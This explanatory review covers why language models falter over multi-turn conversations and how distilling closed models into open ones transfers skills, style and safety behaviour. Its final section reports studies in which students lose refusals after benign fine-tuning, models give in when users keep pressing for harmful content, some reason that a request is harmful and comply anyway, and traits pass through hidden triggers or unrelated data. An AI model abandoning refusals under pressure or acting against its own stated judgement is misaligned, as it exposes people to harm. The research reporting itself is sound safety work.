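In one of the maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes him to have 60. In the version split across five messages, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The next three messages mention his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60. Only the last mentions the melting. A model that answers "three hours" after the fourth message has to change its answer to "five hours" after the fifth.

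The team prepared 600 such instructions across six tasks, including programming, database queries and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece of the instruction per message and rewording it to fit the conversation. Fifteen open and closed models attempted every instruction ten times in each setting, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model did worse on every task when the instructions came in pieces, with an average drop of 39% relative to its score with the full instruction. A selection of results shows how similar the models were:

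| Model | Maths, all at once | Maths, in pieces | Databases, all at once | Databases, in pieces | Share of performance kept, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 70.7 | 93.0 | 46.0 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2 | 64.3 | 97.3 | 43.8 | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4 | 70.0 | 93.9 | 34.9 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 95.5 | 67.3 | 92.1 | 31.5 | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 91.7 | 61.5 | 91.1 | 35.4 | 64% |
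| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 63.9 | 37.4 | 64.1 | 25.9 | 63% |

The eight closed models and the seven open ones both kept an average of 61% of their performance. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their performance, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the problem. Two pieces were enough to produce it in the two models that the team tested for this.

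To find out what had changed, they looked at the ten scores $S$ for each instruction and defined

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude describes a model's best attempts, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst. In piecemeal conversations, aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. A model might solve a problem perfectly in one conversation and fail completely in the next, depending on small differences early on. Setting the models to choose their words with as little randomness as possible didn't solve the problem.

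Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to four behaviours. The models propose complete solutions too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then stick to their first attempts, pay too little attention to the middle of the conversation, and write long replies that introduce further assumptions. Repeating the user's requirements helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions, 59.1 with piecemeal ones, and 76.6 when a final message restated all the piecemeal instructions.

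The drop also depends on the kind of task. Models showed no drop when the team had them translate a document given to them two sentences at a time, because each part can be translated without the rest. The team argues that tests such as MT-Bench overestimate conversational ability for a similar reason.

The simulated users were not very natural. They always supplied all the information in the end, which made the conversations easier than in real life, so Laban and colleagues think their experiments underestimate the problem. On the other hand, the simulated users never objected to a wrong answer, as many real people would. The experiments also covered only tasks with definite solutions, not creative writing or casual chat.

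### Newer tests of open and closed models

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, tested other conversational skills with 273 conversations of up to ten turns, to which the model adds only the last reply. The conversations check whether it:

- follows an instruction from the first message throughout
- connects a new request with something the user mentioned earlier
- edits the right version of a text after several revisions
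- stands by a correct earlier statement when the user contradicts it.

In one item, which closely resembles the dinner for six, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes to make at home.

Of the six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, passing 41.4% of the items, followed by OpenAI's o1-preview with 37.2%. GPT-4o passed 12.5% overall and just 5% of items like the dessert recipes. These scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only the items that at least three of the six models failed, so they are a poor guide to how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The team later added open models, which played no part in that selection, but the best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, still scored only 23.2%. Longer conversations were no harder than short ones, which suggests that the difficulty lies in working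 out which earlier details matter.

In MultiChallenge, a model judge that read the whole conversation and decided whether the reply was acceptable agreed with human raters only 37% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when the judge instead answered a yes-or-no question that people had written for each item, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts. A judge that misses a user's nut allergy can't penalise a student model for missing it, so early studies may have missed many errors of this kind.

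Results from 2026 show the same weakness in newer models. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the third question. A Llama model declined with every turn, reaching 38.8 by the sixth. Follow-up questions may be harder to answer, which could explain part of the drop. Still, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17 points to 9 by the third question.

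*FronTalk* (2026) avoids that ambiguity by giving models the same web design work in one message or over several. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76.1 in a single turn and at most 47.8 over several turns. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which the assistant looks things up in documents, most leading models answered unclear questions by assuming a plausible meaning.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) extends Laban and colleagues' method to questions that require several facts. Scores fell whether or not the model could search for information, and they fell most with the best search method. A highly capable model could lose its whole advantage over weaker ones. Stronger models have since replaced several of those tested in these studies, and the drop may be smaller in the latest models. Still, a high score on single questions is not enough to show that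 a model would teach conversation well.

### Learning from an unreliable teacher

If the teacher guesses at a missing requirement and then sticks to its guess, the transcript trains the student to do the same. However many transcripts the developer buys, the student cannot learn a skill from the teacher's replies if the teacher lacks it. More lifelike simulated users might even make the data worse, because they state their requirements gradually and so give the teacher more chances to go wrong.

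The teachers' failures are mostly due to inconsistency, so developers can work around them. A developer who can check the results, as Prabhakar and colleagues did, can have the teacher attempt each task several times and keep only the successful conversations. The student then learns from conversations that are more reliable than the teacher's usual output. This is much harder for open-ended conversations, where no program can check which attempt succeeded.

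In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop in multi-turn performance comes from models misreading what the user wants, not from a lack of capability. They report a method that substantially reduces the drop in a range of models. According to *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), other researchers have also reduced the drop by changing either the training or how a model handles earlier messages.

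The most direct remedy uses the model's own single-turn answers as examples of correct behaviour. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) point out in *Found in Conversation* that no stronger teacher is available for this skill, since even the leading models have the problem. Their teacher, as in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, is a copy of the model that sees the whole task at once. With this method, open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

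That percentage is relative to each model's own ability, so a small model that no longer gets lost may still solve fewer problems than a large one that still gets lost. A closed teacher could help a model avoid getting lost even if the teacher isn't good at conversation. The developer would give the teacher the complete task in one message, then use its answer as the final reply in a transcript where the user reveals the task bit by bit.

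## What imitation does not copy

A student model can fail to learn even things its teacher does well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ChatGPT's ability students acquired by training on its replies. Alpaca, Vicuna and similar models had just appeared, and many people in the tech industry believed that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

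The team trained three student models, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of text. Most of the text was already public: about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

### Good ratings and flat test scores

About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, although more training data soon stopped improving the ratings. But on standard tests of exam questions (MMLU), programming problems (HumanEval) and facts in Wikipedia (Natural Questions), the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

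The drop was clear on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT replies | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short questions and answers like the test's | 22 | 27 |

The last row comes from a separate dataset that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. Training on it closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one.

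Format may explain part of the difference. Natural Questions counts an answer only if it matches the expected one exactly, so a student model trained to reply in paragraphs can lose the point even when its reply contains the right fact. The narrow dataset taught short answers, which may account for some of its gain. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that training on conversation conflicts with what such tests reward.

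By contrast, using a larger base model steadily raised the test scores. It also raised GPT-4's ratings of the students, which stayed nearly flat as more ChatGPT data was added. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain most from building better base models. In a later experiment by Kong and colleagues, replacing LLaMA with Mistral helped far more than changing the simulator, which is consistent with that conclusion.

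### Why style transfers more easily than knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues believe that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly draws out knowledge it already has. Their imitation dataset was about a thousand times smaller than a pretraining dataset, too small to add much knowledge.

Imitation can, however, teach a model to make things up. One question that the team used as a pattern for the narrow dataset asks who plays the medical examiner in *Hawaii Five-O*, and the answer is Masi Oka. If the student learned that fact in pretraining, the example trains it to state something it has already learned. If it didn't, making those words more probable still lowers the training loss. The student may memorise this one name, but it also learns to answer similar questions confidently, so it will name an actor from a different series whether or not it has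 learned the cast.

Examples in which the teacher admits ignorance do not teach the student to recognise the limits of its own knowledge, because they only show what the teacher does not know. Gudibande and colleagues cite this argument from other researchers but did not test it separately.

One question in the study was how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The study's best imitation model used the same layout and assured tone, but its claims were wrong. For instance, it said that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer such an answer.

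The team measured how closely the students' style approached ChatGPT's. As a ceiling, they compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own answers to the same prompts:

| Compared with ChatGPT's answer | Base LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
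| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens, the student's responses resembled ChatGPT's almost as closely as ChatGPT's responses resembled one another, and most of the change came with the first 20 million tokens.

Students of the same teacher lose variety because they all move towards one way of writing. This came from similarities in the replies, not from repetitive questions. Gudibande and colleagues compared each user's question with the most similar other question in their data and found an average overlap of 8%, against 61% for a well-known set of instructions. These measurements do not show how much one student's answers to the same prompt vary, which would be a more direct test of variety.

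Shared datasets spread a teacher's habits to more models. Zephyr, for example, picked up some of ChatGPT's stock phrases from UltraChat. A student can pick up its teacher's name in the same way if the developer doesn't remove replies where the assistant introduces itself. After DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024, users posted replies in which it identified itself as ChatGPT. These replies are weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because ChatGPT conversations are also common on the web pages that developers use for pretraining.

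### Training on reasoning traces

Gudibande and colleagues tested broad imitation only in a limited way. Their largest dataset was about a fourteenth the size of UltraChat and contained whatever people had happened to post. The team acknowledges that it used simple methods to collect data, and that developers could also use the teacher's judgements for reinforcement learning. Its results with a narrow dataset show that imitation can work when the examples resemble the task.

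The kind of training text also affects what a student model learns. Soon after the study appeared, Microsoft researchers trained a model called Orca on GPT-4's explanations, arguing that a student learns more from these than from answers alone. Training on reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer, extends this idea.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training on questions and answers with training on traces, using Llama 3.2 3B as the student. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the untrained model scored 0.8%. Training on questions and answers raised this to 3.4%, while training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to between 52% and 55%. The starting score below 1% suggests that the model rarely set out a solution, so learning to work step by step probably explains much of the gain. On the harder problems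 in MATH, training on traces brought the student to between 12% and 16%, only one to five points above training on questions and answers. Summaries of the traces, which are often all that a customer of a closed model can get, helped less than the full text but were still useful.

The best-documented case of training on traces is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek built a large reasoning model, mainly through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, then used 800,000 samples from it to train smaller models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the split as about 600,000 samples of reasoning and 200,000 of other tasks, such as writing. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had the complete traces and needed nobody's permission.

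The students were six existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning on them:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
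| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

These gains far exceed any that Gudibande and colleagues saw, but the smallest student still fits their account quite well. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but trailed it by 16 points on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of advanced science where guessing would score 25%. Apparently, a small model can learn a way of working through problems more easily than it can learn a large body of knowledge.

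DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the distilled student of the same size. Distillation was therefore cheaper and better for a small developer. DeepSeek adds that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

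The training text differed in amount as well as kind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens, about 27 times the largest dataset in Gudibande and colleagues' study. The student models also started from newer base models, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much the traces themselves contributed.

### When a stronger teacher stops helping

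Controlled studies show that the strongest available teacher is often not the best choice. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), where students learned from their teachers' probabilities, improving the teacher helped only up to a point, after which the students got worse. The stronger teacher's predictions were harder for the student to match. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The study also found that a student larger than its teacher could overtake it with enough training.

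*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that neither model size nor model family reliably predicted which pairings of teacher and student would succeed when students were trained on reasoning traces. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 often did little to improve a student with 3 billion parameters, while a teacher with 4 billion could be too weak for a student with 14 billion. Traces from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, often worked less well, perhaps because their style of reasoning was unlike the students' own.

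Letting the student write its own attempts doesn't remove the problem. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried two teachers that scored 35.0 and 30.4 on FrontierCS, a computer science benchmark. Both lowered the score of a 9-billion-parameter student. The researchers then trained the student on 1,110 of the stronger teacher's demonstrations to bring it closer to that teacher. In one version of the follow-up training, the student's score fell from 7.58 to 7.05 after four updates. The margin of error was several points, so this shows no clear effect.

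*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports more favourable results for strong teachers. In its experiments with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the advantages of a strong teacher could outweigh the capacity gap, largely because strong teachers made more training data available. Its focus on tasks that the student could not already do well, where there is more to gain, may partly explain the disagreement.

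The paper's advice is to check first that distillation improves on the original student, and then to choose the better teacher if the candidates differ substantially. The first check is easy to neglect, but ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers lowered a Qwen student's score on Dolly.

### How much of open models' progress comes from distillation

Open models have improved a lot since LLaMA. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long they took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Researchers disagree about how much of this progress came from training on closed models' outputs. The debate is mostly about Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models.

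Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation "essential to the rise" of Chinese models and describes step-by-step reasoning as the most valuable thing to copy. Its evidence is Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, which can show that researchers worked on the technique, and even on avoiding detection, but not how much it improved any leading model. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, are more cautious. They list distillation alongside smuggled chips, espionage and other American sources of Chinese capability, and single it out because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it may be easier to stop.

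Others think the share is small. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains then come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model learns from its own attempts. The essay's main example is R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model that learned to reason without example traces. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's.

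R1-Zero supports the argument as it applies to large models and mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone did much worse than its distilled counterpart, so smaller models seem to depend more on a good starting point. R1-Zero was also poor at ordinary chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general instructions, it scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. Someone building a chat model still needs a source of good examples or preferences.

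*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, reaches a similar conclusion by estimating how much data was collected. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's replies on a large scale. The newsletter estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to make a difference, since the developers of Olmo 3, an open American model, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. But the newsletter still doubts that distillation is "a crucial factor", because companies have to work out which outputs help their model and then do their own reinforcement learning. Both authors have helped train models on other models' outputs, which gives them first-hand knowledge of the practice and perhaps a reason to defend it.

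Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about Kimi. She told the broadcaster DW that Kimi's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

Epoch AI takes a middle position and is the only one of these sources to estimate the effect in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation lets a company reach similar broad capabilities with several times less computing, but not ten times less. A fourfold saving, for example, would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5 times.

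The estimate rests on a few rough comparisons. Distilling R1 into Qwen models saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and far more on MATH, so the saving depends heavily on the test. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, yet OpenAI's small models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Crowd workers in 2023 similarly gave favourable ratings to student models that did badly on factual tests.

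Researchers and officials also disagree about whether distilled models are as good as they look. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum's claim that they only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic replies that this was true until recently but no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. Such a result shows that a distilled model need not be worse than its teacher at everything, but it does not show where the skill came from.

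Scores over time have the same limitation. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American policy institute, uses Epoch AI's combined index of more than 50 benchmarks. On this index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and had grown to 9 by November 2025. SCSP is concerned about distillation but accepts that such figures cannot separate its effect from that of Chinese engineering. Separating the two would require training the same model at full scale with and without a closed model's outputs.

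Even that experiment would not show what developers would lose if closed models became unavailable, because they could get replacement data from people. The Zyphra researcher notes that American laboratories pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Buying a model's answers is much cheaper than paying experts.

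## Whether the teacher's safety behaviour carries over

Commercial chat models decline some requests, such as a request for help with breaking into a computer network. A student that learns from their replies may or may not learn this caution too. It depends on which protection one means, because each would have to reach the student by a different route:

| Protection | Where it is | How a student could acquire it |
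|---|---|---|
| Refusal behaviour, a trained tendency to decline harmful requests | In the teacher's weights, and visible in a transcript when a user asks for something harmful | By imitating refusals in its training data |
| Dispositions, such as how a model weighs people's safety against finishing a task | In the teacher's weights, but not visible in ordinary answers | Through small regularities in the teacher's wording, if at all |
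| Service-level safeguards, such as filters, account checks and monitoring | On the provider's computers, outside the model | It can't, so whoever runs the student has to build new ones |

The effect on safety also depends on the model the student starts from. Baize and PlatoLM were trained from base models, which have had no training in declining requests, so any refusals had to come from the new data or the prompt. Many later developers have started from an open chat model that already refuses harmful requests, and distillation can make such a model less safe.

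### Two early claims

Xu and colleagues credited Baize with "guardrails" learned from ChatGPT. They based this on its replies when asked which poison to use on a neighbour's annoying dog and what to do with a stolen iPhone. Alpaca named a poison and suggested selling the phone. ChatGPT and two versions of Baize declined to help with either. The team says these were the first examples it tried.

However, Baize's prompt stated that the assistant always declines to engage with unethical, controversial or sensitive topics. Baize might have refused to recommend a dog poison because of this line rather than what it had learned from ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues attribute the refusals to both the prompt and the training, and acknowledge that changing the prompt could remove the guardrails. Testing Baize without the line, and LLaMA with it, would have separated the two explanations.

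Kong and colleagues argued that PlatoLM would have "fewer harmful moral issues" because its training data came from ChatGPT, which had been through extensive safety training. To check, they measured how likely PlatoLM was to generate the unethical text in Eagle, a dataset drawn from real conversations. A lower score means that the unethical text is less likely. PlatoLM scored −11.0502, and −11.0629 after further training with DPO on examples of harmless answers.

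If these are natural logarithms, the extra safety training made the unethical text only about 1.3% less probable, since $e^{-0.0127} \approx 0.987$. Either PlatoLM had little left to learn about safety or, more likely, the test hardly detects such training. Kong and colleagues point out that other popular models, including some trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, score between −11 and −12. But PlatoLM is at the less favourable end of that range. The paper also gives no score for the base model before training on ChatGPT's replies, so we can't tell from this result whether those replies made a difference.

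More importantly, the score does not measure how often a model refuses. A model can assign a low probability to one particular harmful reply and still help with a harmful request by giving a differently worded reply.

### Why transcripts contain few refusals

A student can imitate refusals only if the transcripts contain some, and ordinary simulated users seldom ask for anything harmful, because their seeds are mostly everyday questions and tasks. If one conversation in 500 contained a 40-token refusal, and the average conversation had 1,300 tokens of replies, refusals would make up about 0.006% of the tokens that count in the training loss.

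Cleaning the data can remove even the refusals it contains. ChatGPT's reply about the stolen iPhone begins "As an AI language model, I cannot endorse", so a filter for stock phrases could delete it along with replies that are simply unhelpful. Zephyr's developers filtered such replies out of UltraChat. In 2023, developers of "uncensored" chatbots deliberately stripped refusals from ShareGPT conversations before training.

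An experiment in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) supports the idea that rare behaviour is hard to learn from text. The researchers built teachers that almost always refused when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text learned little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could learn much more. Students did learn broader traits from the text, including behaviour that helped on a benchmark. Refusing in response to a hidden trigger is an extreme case, but most simulated conversations also contain no harmful requests.

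A developer could have the simulated user ask harmful questions. That would produce more refusals, but a provider that monitors for misuse might close the developer's account.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Training a student model on ordinary conversations can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's safety training, and Tang and Yen (2026) cite this finding in *Imprinting* as a reason for their own experiments. One likely cause is that every example shows the assistant doing what the user asked, and the training loss doesn't reward the model for keeping its refusals.

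Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured this in three families of open models. In each family, a larger chat model taught a smaller one to answer the questions in Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The team also fine-tuned each student on Dolly's own answers, without a teacher. It then tested the students on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that each student complied with:

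| Student and test | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

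Distillation made every student more likely to comply with harmful requests, but fine-tuning without a teacher often reduced safety about as much. In those cases the loss came from further training on harmless examples, regardless of who wrote the answers. Llama's result on HarmBench is the clearest exception. Because the distillation also used the teacher's probabilities, the middle column is closer in method to training on transcripts.

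The damage depended heavily on formatting. Chat models read conversations with special markers that show where each message starts. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out of the training data but kept them in the tests, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 19.2% instead of 51.4%. They conclude that the student's training format is the main cause. Their results for Llama and Gemma don't fully support this, because compliance hardly changed when only the student's text had markers, and the largest increases came when the teacher's text had them too. Leaving out the markers also reduced the gains in following instructions, which are what most developers want from distillation.

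Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a student model on the teacher's text alone. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, an open medical model which they treated as closed, and used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. This cost about $12. All the questions were harmless, and the data contained no refusals.

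They then gave each model 50 harmful medical requests, such as one for a fake prescription. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, compared with 66% for its teacher and 46% for the original Llama model it was trained from.

Jahan and Sun describe this as a collapse of the teacher's safety behaviour, but the teacher gave unsafe answers to two thirds of harmful requests, so it had little safety behaviour to pass on. The original Llama model may also have avoided some unsafe answers because it was worse at answering medical questions, not because it refused. The experiment suggests that training on harmless data can make a student more dangerous. It is weaker evidence that a well-protected teacher's refusals would fail to carry over.

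### Distilling refusals on purpose

Training on a teacher's safe answers doesn't always make a student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) aimed to make students better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but distilling a teacher's responses weakened the students' safety. The paper cites a study from the same period in which training on text and training on probabilities both did harm, and training on probabilities did 50% more.

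Tang and Yen found a similar problem when they gave distilled students additional safety training. Before this training, one Qwen student complied with 21% of HarmBench's requests. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data raised the rate to 60%, whereas DPO with matching prompts lowered it to 7%. For a student based on IBM's Granite, fine-tuning raised compliance from 9% to 65% and DPO lowered it to 0.5%. Zephyr also improved with DPO but not with fine-tuning on only the better answers.

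A reasoning model can give a safe final answer after unsafe reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on a teacher's safe responses still produced harmful ones. The researchers attributed this to risky patterns in the teacher's reasoning traces. In some traces, the teacher never identified the request as harmful. In others, it wavered over whether to help, or mentioned dangerous details, such as the components of a poison, before declining. Deleting every example with these patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers looked for ways to prevent them during distillation.

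*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on traces in which a teacher reasons about whether to answer. The students remained less safe than their teachers, and larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. Weaker teachers did, however, reduce students' general ability more. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model taught a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, the student's general performance fell by 48% to 57%.

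A student's refusals, when they do occur, may be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. For some harmful prompts, whether the model refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead it to refuse in one case and comply in the other. A Qwen student of the same teacher behaved similarly, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that a student may learn what deliberation looks like without learning to deliberate. This would fit the finding that imitation copies style more easily than substance, but the models differ in many other ways, so distillation is only one possible explanation for the difference.

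### Refusals after the first turn

The teachers themselves often stop refusing as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models gave fewer safe responses as users kept pursuing the same harmful aim, and that models that did well on the first turn were not always safe later.

*TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 medical conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. This happened with every model tested, at rates from 24.4% for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

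Developers use these kinds of models as teachers. If a simulated user asks for a dangerous dose, is refused and asks again, the teacher may give in. A student trained on that transcript learns to abandon a refusal when the user insists. If the transcript had been cut off after the first refusal, the student would have learned to refuse.

*When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) tested three distilled open reasoning models over 15 turns and labelled 6,750 of their replies. In one kind of failure, the model correctly reasoned that a request was harmful and that it ought to refuse, but then supplied the harmful content in its answer. The study didn't test the models' teachers, so it can't show whether the students inherited this failure or acquired it during training. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of a student's refusals with its teacher's over several turns.

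### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student might also pick up some of the teacher's safety behaviour from answers that have nothing to do with safety. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Misaligned behaviour could pass to a student in the same way.

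Tang and Yen note that reliable transfer occurred mostly when the teacher and student shared a base model. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why this matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights $\theta_0$, and that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, the teacher's output then changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, its weights change by

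$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the input was. Training the student to match the teacher on lists of numbers therefore moves its weights partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, or doesn't move them at all. The argument applies only to small changes, and it doesn't guarantee that the trait will become noticeable. It also fails if the student and teacher start with different weights. The difference between their outputs then reflects everything else that separates them, and a change that produces a preference for owls in one model may do something unrelated in the other.

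The developer of an open model can't usually meet this condition with a closed teacher, because the student has to start from a different base model, such as Qwen or Llama. Subliminal learning in its original form therefore gives little reason to expect the student to inherit its teacher's dispositions, good or bad. The risk is greater when a company distils one of its own models into another with the same base.

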